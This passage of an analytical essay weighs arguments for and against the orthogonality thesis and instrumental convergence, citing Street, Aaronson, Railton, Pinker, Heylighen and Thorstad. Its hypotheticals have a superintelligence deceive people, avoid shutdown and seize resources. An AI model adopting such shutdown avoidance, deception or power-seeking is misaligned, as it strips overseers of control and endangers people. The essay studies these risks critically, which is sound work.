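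Dung grants the strongest version of internalism and argues that it still does not help. His example is the amoralist professor, who understands ethics but is unmoved by it. A strong internalist can accept that such a professor could exist, but would say that the professor does not sincerely make moral judgements, and either lacks the concepts or uses words such as "ought" only to report what other people call right. Internalism is therefore about when to describe someone as making a moral judgement, and does not predict how learning ethics will affect them. If a machine said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalism would imply only that its statement was insincere.

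A defender could reply that this machine does not really know that killing is wrong, so it is not yet intelligent enough to satisfy the second premise. But if knowing a moral truth includes being moved by it, an agent could have every other intellectual ability and still lack that knowledge. The defender would then be using the second premise to assume that intelligence brings moral motivation, which the argument was meant to prove.

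Psychopaths are the disputed human case. If some of them fully understand that cruelty is wrong but feel no motive to avoid it, they are counterexamples to strong internalism. If they do not really understand that it is wrong, their conduct looks more like a failure of reason. The philosopher Peter Railton has cited their cognitive deficits as evidence that moral learning and other learning depend on each other. Even so, a psychopath who can predict what other people will call wrong has all the moral understanding needed to deceive them.

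The essay on the orthogonality thesis offers two other replies to the example of intelligent psychopaths. One is that no intelligent person is indifferent to their own suffering, so reason might at least make a machine care about its own welfare. The author thinks a superintelligence that cared only about its own happiness might be an improvement on the present world, though this would not reassure people worried about human survival. The other reply is that concern for strangers depends on Parfit's difficult argument that the distinction between oneself and others is arbitrary. People may fail to follow this argument, or may accept it but be too weak-willed to act on it, whereas a fully rational machine would understand it and act on it.

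### A threshold far above the human level

That second reply leads to a more general objection, that good values may require far more intelligence than any human has. According to the essay, clever people disagree about whether certain theories of consciousness are true, but nobody concludes from this that a superintelligence could not settle the matter. Similarly, a survey of chimpanzees, however large, would find no connection between intelligence and knowledge of calculus, because no chimpanzee is anywhere near able to learn it.

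Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, can show how this threshold objection affects the argument from human aims. The calculation starts with three hypotheses, assumed to be equally likely: intelligence has no link to good values, the link begins at the human level, or it begins only far above that level. The evidence is the human record, in which many highly intelligent people have had harmful aims. We would expect this record if there were no link or if the link began only far above the human level, so it gets a probability of 1 under both hypotheses. It would be very surprising if the link began at the human level, so it gets a probability of 0.05 under that hypothesis. These figures are illustrative.

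Multiplying each starting probability by the probability of the evidence, and dividing by the total, gives the results below.

| Hypothesis | Starting probability | Probability of the human record | Probability after the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No link | 1/3 | 1 | 49% |
| Link at the human level | 1/3 | 0.05 | 2% |
| Link far above the human level | 1/3 | 1 | 49% |

The human record is strong evidence against a link at the human level, but it does not help decide between the other two hypotheses. More atrocities by brilliant people would not help either, because both hypotheses predict them equally well. The probability of a link somewhere on the scale falls from 67% to 51%, which weakens the optimist's case but is far from refuting it.

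The evidence does not favour a distant threshold over no link. The two started out equally likely and remain so. Someone who began with 60% on no link, 35% on a link at the human level and 5% on a distant threshold would finish at about 90%, 3% and 7%. Any case for the distant threshold has to rest on something other than this evidence, such as the argument from moral realism.

The hypothesis also requires the link between intelligence and good values to be almost invisible among humans. If values improved steadily with intelligence, gifted people should have at least slightly better values than average people, and the lack of such a trend would be evidence against steady improvement. A distant threshold also would not protect anyone from machines below it. A system much better than any human at planning, but still short of the threshold, would be able to do enormous harm and would lack the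 good values that were supposed to prevent it. Developers who increased capability gradually would build such a system before they built one that passed the threshold.

This objection is also awkward to combine with Müller and Cannon's argument, in which people's ability to revise their goals is evidence of what general intelligence can do. If human reflection counts as evidence, so do cases of people who reflect at length and remain cruel.

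### Indifference to future Tuesdays

This view assumes that a goal can be irrational in itself. The standard test case is Parfit's man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. The essay on the orthogonality thesis argues that a fully rational person would see that the day of the week has no bearing on how bad a pain is, and would start to care about pain on Tuesdays. By the same reasoning, a fully rational machine would see that paperclips are not worth pursuing.

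The philosopher Sharon Street has defended the man. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes two ways Street interprets the case. In one, his indifference ends when Tuesday begins. He books an agonising operation for Tuesday to avoid a milder pain on another day, then wakes up on Tuesday horrified and tries to cancel it. His earlier and later selves work against each other, almost as if a different person took over his body once a week.

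In the other, he is indifferent on Tuesdays as well. Street calls this man Indy and imagines that some strange evolutionary history has made him able to feel pain on Tuesdays with detachment, like a Buddhist monk on hot coals. This makes him seem less irrational. But according to the reply to Street, if Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he would notice that pain had stopped bothering him and conclude that it must be Tuesday. His preference may depend on how the pain feels, not the date.

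To isolate the date, the reply offers Indy a choice between two sessions in a machine that can produce any experience. In one, he suffers intensely on a Tuesday, but the operators first convince him that it is Wednesday so that he cannot detach himself. In the other, he suffers moderately on a real Wednesday. If he chooses the Wednesday session, he is just trying to suffer less, like anyone else. If he chooses the Tuesday session, he is truly indifferent to Tuesdays, and the reply concludes that he seems as irrational as ever.

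That conclusion is hard to resist, but it rests on intuition, and as Bostrom points out, the man could still be an excellent planner. It also does not explain how becoming more intelligent would make him care. Telling him that his preference is arbitrary will not change it if he already knows this and has no wish to be different. The case also concerns only his own pain. To conclude that rational agents care about other people, the essay still needs Parfit's further argument that the boundary between oneself and others is arbitrary too.

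### The coherent Caligula

The philosopher Allan Gibbard used the Roman emperor Caligula as an example in a 1999 discussion of Christine Korsgaard's Kantian ethics. As *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* summarises it, an ideally coherent version of Caligula judges that he has reason to torture people for fun. He has thought this judgment through, and it conflicts with nothing else he believes or values.

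Street's theory, constructivism, implies that Caligula is right about his reasons. It holds that a person has a reason to do something if the judgement that they have one survives scrutiny from the standpoint of their other judgements about reasons. Guardo, in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, reports that Street accepts this result and considers a coherent Caligula entirely possible. She treats the Tuesday man in the same way. As Walden (2018) explains her position in *Practical Reason Not as Such*, if someone can coherently and self-consciously remain indifferent to pain on Tuesdays or to the suffering of others, there is no ground for saying that they have a reason to prevent it. Korsgaard disagrees, arguing that anyone who reasons about what to do is already committed to Kant's categorical imperative, from which specific duties follow. If she is right,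 Caligula only appears to be coherent.

Whether Caligula is unintelligent, irrational or only bad therefore depends on the theory. He is intelligent by Bostrom's definition, because he plans well. Korsgaard would call him irrational, because he breaks a principle that his own reasoning commits him to. A moral realist would say he has missed a truth about cruelty, which makes him ignorant as well as bad. On Street's view, he has made no mistake. People who value his victims' lives still have good reason to stop him, but they should not expect to persuade him by argument.

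Even under Street's theory, much human folly is error. Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, identifies two kinds of mistake it allows. People can be wrong about the facts, like an animal that values survival and eats a poisonous plant. They can also make a judgement that conflicts with their other values. In one of Street's examples, a woman with a nut allergy judges that she must eat a bowl of chilli containing nuts, and also that she must live a long and healthy life. Street says the more deeply held judgement takes precedence, so the woman is wrong about the chilli by her own standards. A financier who ruins the family he was trying to provide for is wrong in the same way.

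Greif doubts that Street can justify this rule. He imagines Joe, who values his health more than smoking but reasons from the pleasure of smoking to the conclusion that he need not live long. Joe values badly, but he still values something, and valuing something does not by itself require him to start with his strongest value. If Greif is right, even the ordinary verdict that Joe is foolish requires a standard from outside Joe's own judgements.

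Street also imagines a simple organism that values only its own death. The organism makes no mistake in valuing death, because it has no other value by which to judge that one. A paperclip maximiser with a single final goal is in the same position. Reflection corrects the financier because he already cares about something good, his family, but it would only make Caligula a more efficient torturer.

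### What remains once "intelligence" has a fixed meaning

Part of this dispute is about how to define intelligence. Under Bostrom's definition, a foolish final goal is not in itself a failure of intelligence. Müller and Cannon agree, since they accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence. If intelligence also requires good judgement about ends, then Ishii was not fully intelligent, and neither is any machine with terrible goals.

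Yudkowsky pointed out that what we call such a machine makes no difference to how dangerous it is. Its builders could not assume that a machine able to outplan them was intelligent in the broader sense, and they would have to examine its goals to find out. Müller and Cannon themselves warn that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

Müller and Cannon would still disagree with Häggström about whether a machine could think widely enough to escape human control without also coming to question its own goals. Müller and Cannon see no natural stopping point between those two abilities. Häggström expects any such questioning to serve the goal the machine already has. This disagreement is about how minds work, so changing the definition of intelligence cannot settle it.

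Whether there are motivating moral truths is also a substantive question, not only a verbal one. Häggström thinks the possibility that there may be lowers the risk from AI but doesn't remove it. He puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity in the next hundred years at roughly 10%.

He also describes an intermediate possibility, suggested to him by Armstrong, that a superintelligence revising its goals might move towards one of a limited number of stable endpoints. If the orthogonality thesis is right, almost any goal can be an endpoint, while the argument from realism and internalism allows only one. If there are several, some good for humans and some terrible, the outcome depends on the machine's initial goals. Its developers would have to work out which endpoints were good and choose initial goals close enough to one of them that the machine would reach it through its own reflection.

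## The view that intelligence tends to improve what people want

A person can accept that intelligence does not guarantee good values and still think that it usually improves what people want. Scott Aaronson takes this position in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), a post he wrote during a year of safety work at OpenAI, after friends asked why he was not more frightened. Part of his answer is openly emotional, since fearing a stranger for being cleverer than everyone else reminds him of the bullies who tormented clever children when he was at school. The rest is an argument about how intelligence and goals are related in people, drawing on education, moral reform and the Second World War.

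### The Pretty Large Angle Thesis

Aaronson grants that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as some people with IQs of 180 have mastered philosophy, literature and science but now care mostly about orgasms or heroin. But he thinks that when intelligence and goals diverge this much, "there was normally some effort spent prying them apart". He therefore rejects what he calls the practical version of the orthogonality thesis, and says he believes at most in the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis".

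The joke has an exact meaning in statistics. A researcher who measures two traits in a group can represent each trait as an arrow, and the correlation between the traits is the cosine of the angle between the arrows. The correlation is zero at 90 degrees, 0.17 at 80 degrees, and 0.5 at 60 degrees. Aaronson names no angle, and there is no agreed scale for how good a person's values are. If there were one, and both traits followed a bell curve, some people three standard deviations above average in intelligence would still have worse values than the average person. About 30% of them would if the angle were 80 degrees, and about 4% if it were 60. A pretty large angle leaves room for many brilliant people with bad aims, so Ishii and the other scientists on Armstrong's list do not refute Aaronson. Such an angle is also limited comfort to anyone who has to deal with one particular superintelligence.

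In the comments under the post, Aaronson narrows his claim. In his experience, kindliness doesn't correlate with education or intelligence, but he thinks that "making morally justified decisions even in novel or unfamiliar situations" does. This is easier to believe, but it helps his case less. A doctor who cares about her patients will treat them better if she can think through a case that no rule covers, but a torturer has no use for that skill. If intelligence sharpens moral judgement but does not make anyone kinder, a superintelligence's kindness would have to come from something other than its intelligence.

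The heroin example is also weak evidence that separating intelligence from good goals takes effort. The addict started with ordinary human concerns, and a drug overrode them. Nearly every human starts with both an ability to learn and some concern for other people, so separating the two takes something unusual, but a machine might never have had that concern.

Yudkowsky responded to the post by referring Aaronson to his own essay on the orthogonality thesis. Aaronson replied that if the thesis is only that a paperclip-maximising superintelligence could exist, he is "fully on board with it". His doubts are about the minds people are likely to build. He expects these to resemble GPT, the model behind ChatGPT, and to learn about the world and about what they ought to do "as part of the same package". He left open whether this meant rejecting the strong form of the thesis, which is that a mind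 with a strange goal is no harder to create than one with an ordinary goal, except where the goal itself is harder to pursue.

On the usual account, a paperclip maximiser would master human moral philosophy to deceive people but never use it to question its own goal. Aaronson accepts that this is possible but denies that it is trivial. He suggests that future systems may have partial or changeable goals, and that a machine would not turn people into paperclips if one of its goals were "the pursuit and application of wisdom". But a machine that pursues wisdom already has a good final goal, and Aaronson does not explain how intelligence would give it that goal.

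### Education and moral reform

Aaronson's first piece of evidence is education. He argues that people who accept the practical version of the thesis cannot see education as a way to improve people morally. They would have to think it only makes people better at getting what they already want, so they should prefer that anyone who does not share their values stay ignorant. Aaronson thinks education does improve people, so he rejects the thesis. He allows for exceptions such as A. Q. Khan, who helped Pakistan build nuclear weapons and sold the technology abroad, and says the world would have been better off if Khan had never learned how to do so.

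One reader of Aaronson's post resolved this dilemma by arguing that a believer in the thesis can value education because typical human brains respond well to it, which needn't be true of minds in general. Another reader pointed out that people already judge education by who is learning what. Few would want North Korea to know more about nuclear weapons, for example. Both replies are right, and a teacher can expect schooling to make children better people without expecting it to do the same for a machine.

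Aaronson also says that education widened people's sympathies, and so led to the abolition of slavery, the emancipation of women and the growth of individual rights. But if he means that people became more intelligent in Bostrom's sense, the timing is wrong. Human brains hardly changed between 1750, when Britain was a leading slave-trading nation, and 1850, by which time it had outlawed slavery in most of its empire.

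Learned people had also accepted slavery for millennia, and Aristotle defended it. Education seems to have improved Thomas Jefferson's opinions far more than his conduct, since he condemned slavery in writing but owned more than six hundred people over his lifetime.

Reform also took organisation, money and force. Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, rose in 1791 and won their freedom by war. British campaigners spent decades gathering petitions and organising boycotts of sugar. When Parliament voted to end slavery in 1833, it paid the slaveholders £20 million in compensation. The United States abolished slavery only after a civil war. Votes for women did not simply follow wealth and schooling either. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, but Switzerland, one of the richest and best-educated countries, did not do so nationally until 1971. Swiss men had rejected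 the idea in a referendum in 1959.

A defender of Aaronson can reply that campaigners needed facts and arguments to persuade people. British abolitionists printed a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* that showed captives packed in rows, and many people read the memoir of Olaudah Equiano, who had survived slavery. Most people who signed the petitions stood to gain nothing from abolition. They learned facts, followed an argument and came to want something different. Wealth and institutions may explain why the campaign succeeded when it did, but they less easily explain why so many people joined it.

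This is the best evidence for Aaronson's view, and a superintelligence would certainly know the facts and be able to follow the arguments. But the diagram moved people who already hated to see others suffer. Someone without that feeling would have learned from it only how many captives fit on a ship. The history suggests that knowledge can extend people's sympathy to others they had not sympathized with before, but it includes no example of knowledge creating sympathy in someone who had none.

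Another reader argued that even if Aaronson is right that becoming more intelligent makes people more moral, AI tools let people write and reason like someone far more intelligent without becoming more moral themselves. The reader predicted that "a billion racist Shakespeares" would appear long before anyone builds a superintelligence. AI could therefore weaken the link between intelligence and morality that Aaronson finds reassuring.

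### The Second World War as a test

Aaronson calls the Second World War a "gargantuan, civilization-scale test" of the orthogonality thesis. He says the more moral side won partly because its morality attracted smarter and more thoughtful people. The Allies had the physicists who built the atomic bomb, the mathematicians who broke the Axis codes, and philosophers such as Bertrand Russell and Karl Popper. In his view, Nazis with doctorates and professorships were mostly second-raters who resented better colleagues such as Max Planck and David Hilbert. He names the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as two of the few exceptions.

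Other examples include Lenard and his fellow Nobel laureate Johannes Stark, who campaigned together against "Jewish physics". Of the fifteen officials who met at Wannsee in 1942 to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews, eight held doctorates. German doctors joined the Nazi Party at a far higher rate than the general population. Even scientists who despised the Nazis did not always resist them. Planck remained president of Germany's main research society until 1937, although it had begun dismissing Jewish staff in 1933.

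A reader of the post mentioned the engineers who used concentration camp labour to build rockets for bombarding Britain. Aaronson answered that "the good guys had better scientists who built better weapons". But having more talent on the good side doesn't show that talented people tend to be good, because many of the scientists did not choose a side on moral grounds. Germany dismissed its Jewish professors from 1933 onwards, and refugees such as Leo Szilard and Hans Bethe later worked on the Allied bomb. As another reader observed, wanting freedom or safety does not make someone more moral. The refugees' departure shows that persecution drives talent away, which is a good argument for tolerance, but it is not evidence that intelligence improves goals.

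Talented people also moved to the winning side after the war for reasons that had little to do with morality. Wernher von Braun, who had led the development of the German rockets, went to the United States and later directed work on the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon.

The Allied victory had other causes too. Codebreaking helped a great deal, but the atomic bomb came too late to affect the war against Germany, which surrendered two months before the first test in July 1945. One reader noted that the Red Army did by far the most fighting against the Nazis, and that it fought for another totalitarian state, whose leader had purged its intellectuals. Another argued that Germany and its allies lost because they attacked a larger coalition, and that the same thing had happened in the First World War, when there were no fascist governments. Learning does not reliably bring victory. In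 1258 a Mongol army sacked Baghdad, then one of the world's great centres of scholarship.

The argument is partly right, because a regime that expels or murders people for their ancestry or opinions loses their help, which may put cruel regimes at some disadvantage. A human tyrant needs engineers, officials and soldiers, some of whom may flee or refuse to serve. But a superintelligence that could copy itself might not need to recruit anyone.

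### Whether the tendency depends on being human

Yudkowsky objected in the comments that even a strong tendency among people might depend on feelings that most people share. All of Aaronson's evidence comes from humans, whose minds and cultures have much in common. Greater intelligence might change an alien mind's motives without bringing them closer to human ones. Like Armstrong, Yudkowsky thinks reflection has several possible endpoints, and he does not expect a machine that started with the goal of making paperclips to end up friendly to humans.

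Aaronson readily agreed that his evidence was human. He was introspecting and blogging, not proving theorems or running experiments, and he is far more pessimistic than Yudkowsky about what anyone can learn about future AI by thinking alone. This is a fair answer to people who are certain of disaster, since they haven't observed superintelligence either, but it also limits how reassuring his own comparison can be.

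Aaronson estimated a chance of about 2% that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, and a similar or higher chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity. A reader asked how an analogy with humans could justify so much confidence. Aaronson replied that he was not especially confident and that the analogy only lowered his estimate. Other reasons must therefore account for most of the difference between an even chance and 2%.

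Aaronson's *My podcast with Dan Faggella* (2024) suggests that every thriving civilisation, human or not, might accept the Golden Rule, treating others as one would want to be treated, just as all would agree that 5 is a prime number. In the comments, Aaronson added that he was not confident of moral realism and only wanted to keep the possibility open. The proposal is plausible for beings of roughly equal power, who all gain if everyone follows the rule. It is less plausible between the strong and the weak, since humans have thrived and have taught the Golden Rule for thousands of years, but few apply it to weaker animals such as chickens.

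By 2025 Aaronson was more worried. He had read a draft of Yudkowsky and Soares's book on superintelligence, and in a post named after it, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he wrote that he did not know whether an AI's goals were orthogonal to its abilities "in the sense that will matter in practice". He was still less sure of disaster than they were, but he wanted governments to be more cautious about AI. In a reply to a reader, he gave a human version of the thesis, which is that having a PhD doesn't make a person any less likely to become a Nazi. He was sceptical of strong forms of this claim, but did not think the answer was obvious. He then discussed the thesis with Soares at LessOnline, a blogging conference in Berkeley, as he writes in *Guess I’m A Rationalist Now*.

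### A common root for knowledge and ethics

To answer Yudkowsky, Aaronson needs a reason to expect the same tendency in nonhuman minds. Peter Railton suggests one in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020). He considers what makes an agent sensitive to ethical concerns, meaning that it reliably notices features such as harm or unfairness and responds to them appropriately.

If engineers could add sensitivity to ethical features to an already complete intelligence, they could presumably also remove it without making the system less intelligent. Railton thinks the two may have a "root connection", because an agent learns to respond to evidence and to ethical features through the same process. Removing one would then damage the other.

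His case begins with infants. A baby learns by predicting what will happen next and adjusting when it is wrong. It cannot check whether its eyes and ears are reliable without using them, so it has to trust them provisionally. It also has to trust people provisionally, because a baby that trusted nobody until it had proof would miss the experiences that could teach it whom to trust.

Other people are also the most important part of a baby's surroundings, so the baby has to learn to predict them. To do this well, it must recognise that they have goals and beliefs different from its own. Railton compares this to an animal learning a map of its territory as well as the view from where it stands. Ethical judgement requires a similar ability, because a person must consider how an action affects everyone involved and not only themselves.

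Railton supports this account with studies of young children. Toddlers will try to help a stranger who is struggling with a task, without encouragement or promise of reward. Three- and four-year-olds in a range of cultures resist an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair. Two-year-olds solve problems on their own about as well as chimpanzees of the same age, but they can also spontaneously work together on a task and share the rewards with their partners, which even adult chimpanzees do not do. Railton attributes much of the later gap between the species to this cooperation, which made language and accumulated knowledge possible.

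He also cites reviews of brain-imaging studies, which find that moral judgement relies heavily on a network that people also use to remember, imagine the future and work out what others are thinking. This is evidence against a separate moral module in the brain, but weaker evidence that intelligence brings good motives, because a swindler also has to imagine the future and work out what a victim is thinking.

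Railton accepts that selfish people can be clever, and that manipulative people can do well for a long time by taking advantage of others' trust. But he distinguishes exploiting a community that shares knowledge from building and sustaining one. No known human community consists mainly of people who play trust games in the purely self-interested way that manipulative people favour. He gives the example of self-driving cars, which would learn to drive safely much faster if they pooled their data than if each used its own to gain an advantage over the rest.

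Much of this reasoning does not depend on human biology. Any group of agents that learn from one another could benefit from starting with some trust, and Railton does not think a machine would need human feelings to take part. It could predict people's states of mind and give their goals some weight for their own sake. His argument therefore answers Yudkowsky's objection more directly than Aaronson's does.

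Dung replies that the result might only be a machine like the amoralist professor, good at ethics but unmoved by it. He also points out that Railton does not claim that every superintelligence must be moral, so Railton's view is compatible with the orthogonality thesis as literally stated. But if most machines became moral as they became superintelligent, there would be much less reason to fear them.

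Dung's reply does not fully answer the argument, because Railton describes motives as well as understanding. His infant is curious, and it is inclined to trust and cooperate before it has any guarantee of benefiting. If a mind needs such motives in order to learn, then some abilities require certain goals, which is what Dung says a critic of the thesis would have to show. But an agent could have these motives for selfish reasons and stop cooperating once it no longer benefited. Toddlers help others without a reward, which suggests that human cooperation is not purely selfish, but this does not show that the same would be true of a machine.

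A machine might also be able to skip the cooperative stage. Railton suggests that machines could learn by observing countless hours of human behaviour, much as infants do. But a machine trained on recordings and text could acquire, without cooperating with anyone, knowledge that people built up through centuries of cooperation. It would resemble the manipulative person who profits from a community that others maintain.

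People can also cooperate within a group while doing great harm to outsiders. Railton himself notes that humans have overrun the planet while chimpanzees may disappear from the wild as their habitat shrinks. By his account, cooperation made humans so capable, but they did not extend it to chimpanzees. He also acknowledges that children start to favour their own group as they learn more about social life. The slave trade depended on trust among captains, investors and insurers, and a conqueror needs soldiers who will risk their lives for one another.

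Railton hopes that superintelligent machines would see that humans are worth more as partners than as "peons or fodder", especially if the machines had grown up working with people. He compares them to corporations and governments, which are powerful and have no feelings, though people can still bargain with them and hold them to agreements. Such agreements work best when other institutions can enforce them and each side needs something from the other. Those conditions could well hold for machines with roughly human abilities, and Kiener, in *Peter Railton’s Uehiro Lectures 2022*, reports that Railton's later lectures were mainly about the partially intelligent systems already in use. But a superintelligence might need nothing from humans, and would then keep its agreements only if it cared about them for some other reason.

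## The view that human drives say little about machines

Aaronson and Railton both treat people as a guide to what intelligent machines will want. Other writers think people are a poor guide to whether a machine's aims will be good or bad, because human drives come from an evolutionary history that no machine shares. On this view, the financier and the general are evidence only about primates. It is a mistake to expect a machine to crave power, since that craving comes from human ancestry rather than from intelligence.

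### Pinker on conquest

The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), defines intelligence as "the ability to deploy novel means to attain a goal". The goal must come from elsewhere. Human goals came from natural selection, a competitive process, so human reasoning is accompanied by a wish to dominate rivals and amass resources. Pinker attributes that wish to "a circuit in the limbic brain of a certain species of primate" and sees no reason to expect it in a machine that engineers design for another purpose.

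Pinker argues that intelligence helps to explain how the conquistadors could take Mexico and Peru, but not why they wanted to. He is responding to a popular analogy, which holds that because humans exterminated less intelligent animals, and technologically advanced societies enslaved or annihilated less advanced ones, a machine smarter than humans would do the same to them.

Pinker therefore agrees with Bostrom more than his reputation as a critic suggests. In the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), a podcast debate with the computer scientist Russell, he describes the orthogonality thesis as a fancy name for Hume's distinction between goals and intelligence, which he accepts. He then uses it to argue against the analogy between humans and machines, since intelligence no more brings a desire for conquest than it brings good goals.

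This argument works well against the example of the conquistadors but less well against that of the dodo, which Pinker also mentions. The Dutch sailors who landed on Mauritius in 1598 had no wish to dominate the dodo. They hunted it for food, and the rats and pigs that came on the ships ate its eggs. Within a century it was extinct. A machine could likewise harm people in the course of doing something else.

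Pinker separately considers the danger that a machine will cause harm by misunderstanding its instructions, and he calls such scenarios self-refuting. He argues that they require designers who are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the planet without testing it. They also require a machine that can rewire brains but cannot work out what its makers meant. In his view, weighing conflicting goals and understanding a speaker's intentions are part of intelligence.

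He changes the meaning of "intelligence" between his two arguments. He says that goals are external to intelligence when he rejects the conquest analogy, but he judges a machine by its goals when he rejects the paperclip maximiser, saying that a machine with a single goal would be "self-evidently unintelligent". A machine can weigh only the goals it has, and knowing what its makers meant does not give it the goal of complying.

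Pinker's point about the designers is better, because it concerns how people behave. Russell answers it with an exchange he had with Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist. LeCun had said that only someone extremely stupid would give a powerful system the wrong objective and deploy it worldwide. Russell asked about click-through, the practice of choosing posts by how likely users are to click on them. LeCun replied that Facebook had dropped it years ago because it was the wrong objective. Competent engineers had therefore made the mistake LeCun thought unlikely. They had also noticed and corrected it, as Pinker would expect, but only because the system had no means of stopping them.

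### Heylighen on living things and language models

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, develops the biological argument and applies it to language models. A living thing dies if it stops rebuilding itself from food and energy, so some things are good for it and others are bad. A bacterium changes direction when it senses that food is getting scarcer. An animal spits out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it, so its sense of taste corrects a mistake that natural selection would otherwise eliminate by killing the animal. Humans have inherited a great many such mechanisms, including the instinct for dominance that Heylighen blames for wars, coups and competition for wealth.

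A language model does not have to maintain itself. If the electricity fails, it stops, and the data centre's staff deal with the problem. It takes its goals from its users, and people select it for being useful to them. Heylighen thinks this selection tends to make AI submissive, even sycophantic, rather than domineering.

Heylighen also argues that models trained on human text absorb human values along with human knowledge. A model asked to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will probably write that it is wrong, because that is what people usually write. Asked to design a paperclip factory, it will not suggest human bodies as a raw material, because nothing in its training makes this a plausible step in such a plan. Heylighen therefore denies that the orthogonality thesis applies to language models. His conclusion is similar to Pinker's but starts from the opposite premise,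 since Pinker separates intelligence from values and Heylighen says language models learn both together.

The two halves of Heylighen's case are hard to reconcile. He argues that a model lacks human drives because it lacks human history. He also argues that it picks up human values from the written record of that history, but the people who wrote the record had those drives. Heylighen assumes that most authors follow conventional ethics, and he considers it "highly unlikely" that the texts include plans to murder, embezzle or overthrow an elected government. Yet libraries hold many crime novels, works of war propaganda and memoirs of conquerors. Even historians who condemn a coup usually explain what the plotters wanted and how they went about it.

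Heylighen could reply that most writers disapprove of such things, so the most likely continuation of a text will disapprove too. But what is likely depends on what came before, and he says himself that models express different and even inconsistent values in response to different prompts. After ten pages about a scheming courtier, the most plausible next paragraph may be another scheme. A model could acquire a motive to survive or to rule in this way without having a body to preserve. Heylighen would call this an acquired preference rather than an inherent value, but a motive can direct what a system does wherever it came from. Experiments are needed to find out how often real models act on such motives.

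Heylighen also limits his reassurance to systems like present language models. If AI agents could copy themselves with variations, the versions best at copying themselves would multiply and could evolve values of their own. They might then compete with humans for electricity. He therefore advises against giving agents the power to replicate.

### Seeking resources without an evolved drive

In their main reply to Pinker and Heylighen, critics accept what the two say about biology but argue that a machine could seek money, computers and protection from being switched off simply because these would help it achieve its goal. This is called the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom compares such behavior to filing a tax return. Nobody has a drive to file one, but people do because the trouble from not filing would interfere with much else that they want. In the Future of Life Institute debate,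 Russell says he knows of no serious thinker in the field who attributes the risk to a will to dominance, and he accuses Pinker of attacking a straw man.

It makes little difference that the goal comes from a user. An assistant told to raise as much money as possible for a charity has the same reasons to gather resources as one that has this goal of its own.

People accumulate wealth largely for social reasons, but Bostrom argues that a machine without such motives could still have reason to acquire more computing power than it needs to run its own mind. A superintelligence could use extra matter and energy to think faster, run for longer, make backups or build defences. Even if it cared only about what happened on one planet, it could use resources from elsewhere to protect that planet.

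This prediction depends on whether the machine makes plans to achieve lasting goals, whether taking resources would help enough to outweigh the drawbacks, and whether anything else it values would stop it. It would be just as strong if people had never fought a war. Conquerors illustrate how useful resources are, but they provide little evidence on any of these points.

Pinker gives two counterexamples to the idea that intelligent systems must protect themselves. An iPhone does nothing to stop its owner from dropping it into a toilet, and a honeybee dies when it stings to defend its colony. These examples show that not every complex system works to preserve itself, but they do not contradict instrumental convergence, which predicts that an agent will protect itself only while its survival helps its goal. The phone does not make plans, and the bee's death serves the colony.

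Heylighen objects that the necessary planning is impossible. A chess player who has about 30 possible moves on each of 60 turns faces roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> possible sequences, more than there are particles in the universe. The real world is far more complicated, and a machine determined to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider hurricanes, rust, termites, nesting birds and much else. No computer could work through all the possibilities, so an intelligent system must ignore almost all of them. Heylighen argues that it needs a rich set of values to judge which ones are relevant.

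Heylighen is right that no agent could remove every obstacle, but an agent can seek resources without listing the obstacles first. People save money because they cannot foresee what they will need. Chess programs show that a system can narrow its search without having human values. In *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Stockfish plays better than any human without feeling happy or sad. It protects its pawns when this helps it win and has no attachment to them. Chess is a small domain with fixed rules, so Stockfish's success does not show that the same approach would work everywhere. But Heylighen's argument shows only that an agent needs some way to judge relevance, and that could be a set of learned shortcuts unrelated to ethics.

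### From useful power to catastrophic power

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that defenders of the thesis move too quickly from the claim that power is useful to the claim that agents will pursue it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. It also matters how much power an agent would pursue. Most people want a salary, far fewer would rob a bank, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. An argument that machines will cause a catastrophe has to show that they would seek that much power.

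Some researchers have tried to support the thesis with mathematics. Thorstad examines a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which implies that, in a certain sense, most possible goals favour keeping options open and so avoiding shutdown. As a simplified example, suppose that a machine can settle permanently in any one of ten states, one of which is being switched off. If someone assigns a different value to each state at random, being switched off will be the best state only one time in ten. In the other nine cases, the machine has a reason to avoid it.

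Thorstad responds by replacing the switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the machine can enter but never leave. In each of them it does something like counting sheep. If there are 91 Dreamland states and nine others, the same reasoning implies that 91 machines in 100 would choose to count sheep forever. If that is correct, designers have an easy way to make machines harmless. But if a sophisticated machine would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, counting states is not a good way to predict what machines will do.

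*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* is more sympathetic to the thesis. It treats an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of results, and proves that, on some versions of this definition, an agent with unknown goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. But many options cannot be ranked this way, because different goals call for different kinds of power.

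In one of its proofs, an agent chooses between two kinds of influence over ten possible outcomes. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 1/4, with each of the others at 1/12. The table shows how well two agents could expect to do if a good outcome is worth 1 and a bad one 0.

| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome more likely |
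|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (nine good outcomes, one bad) | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please (one good outcome, nine bad) | 0.11 | 0.25 |

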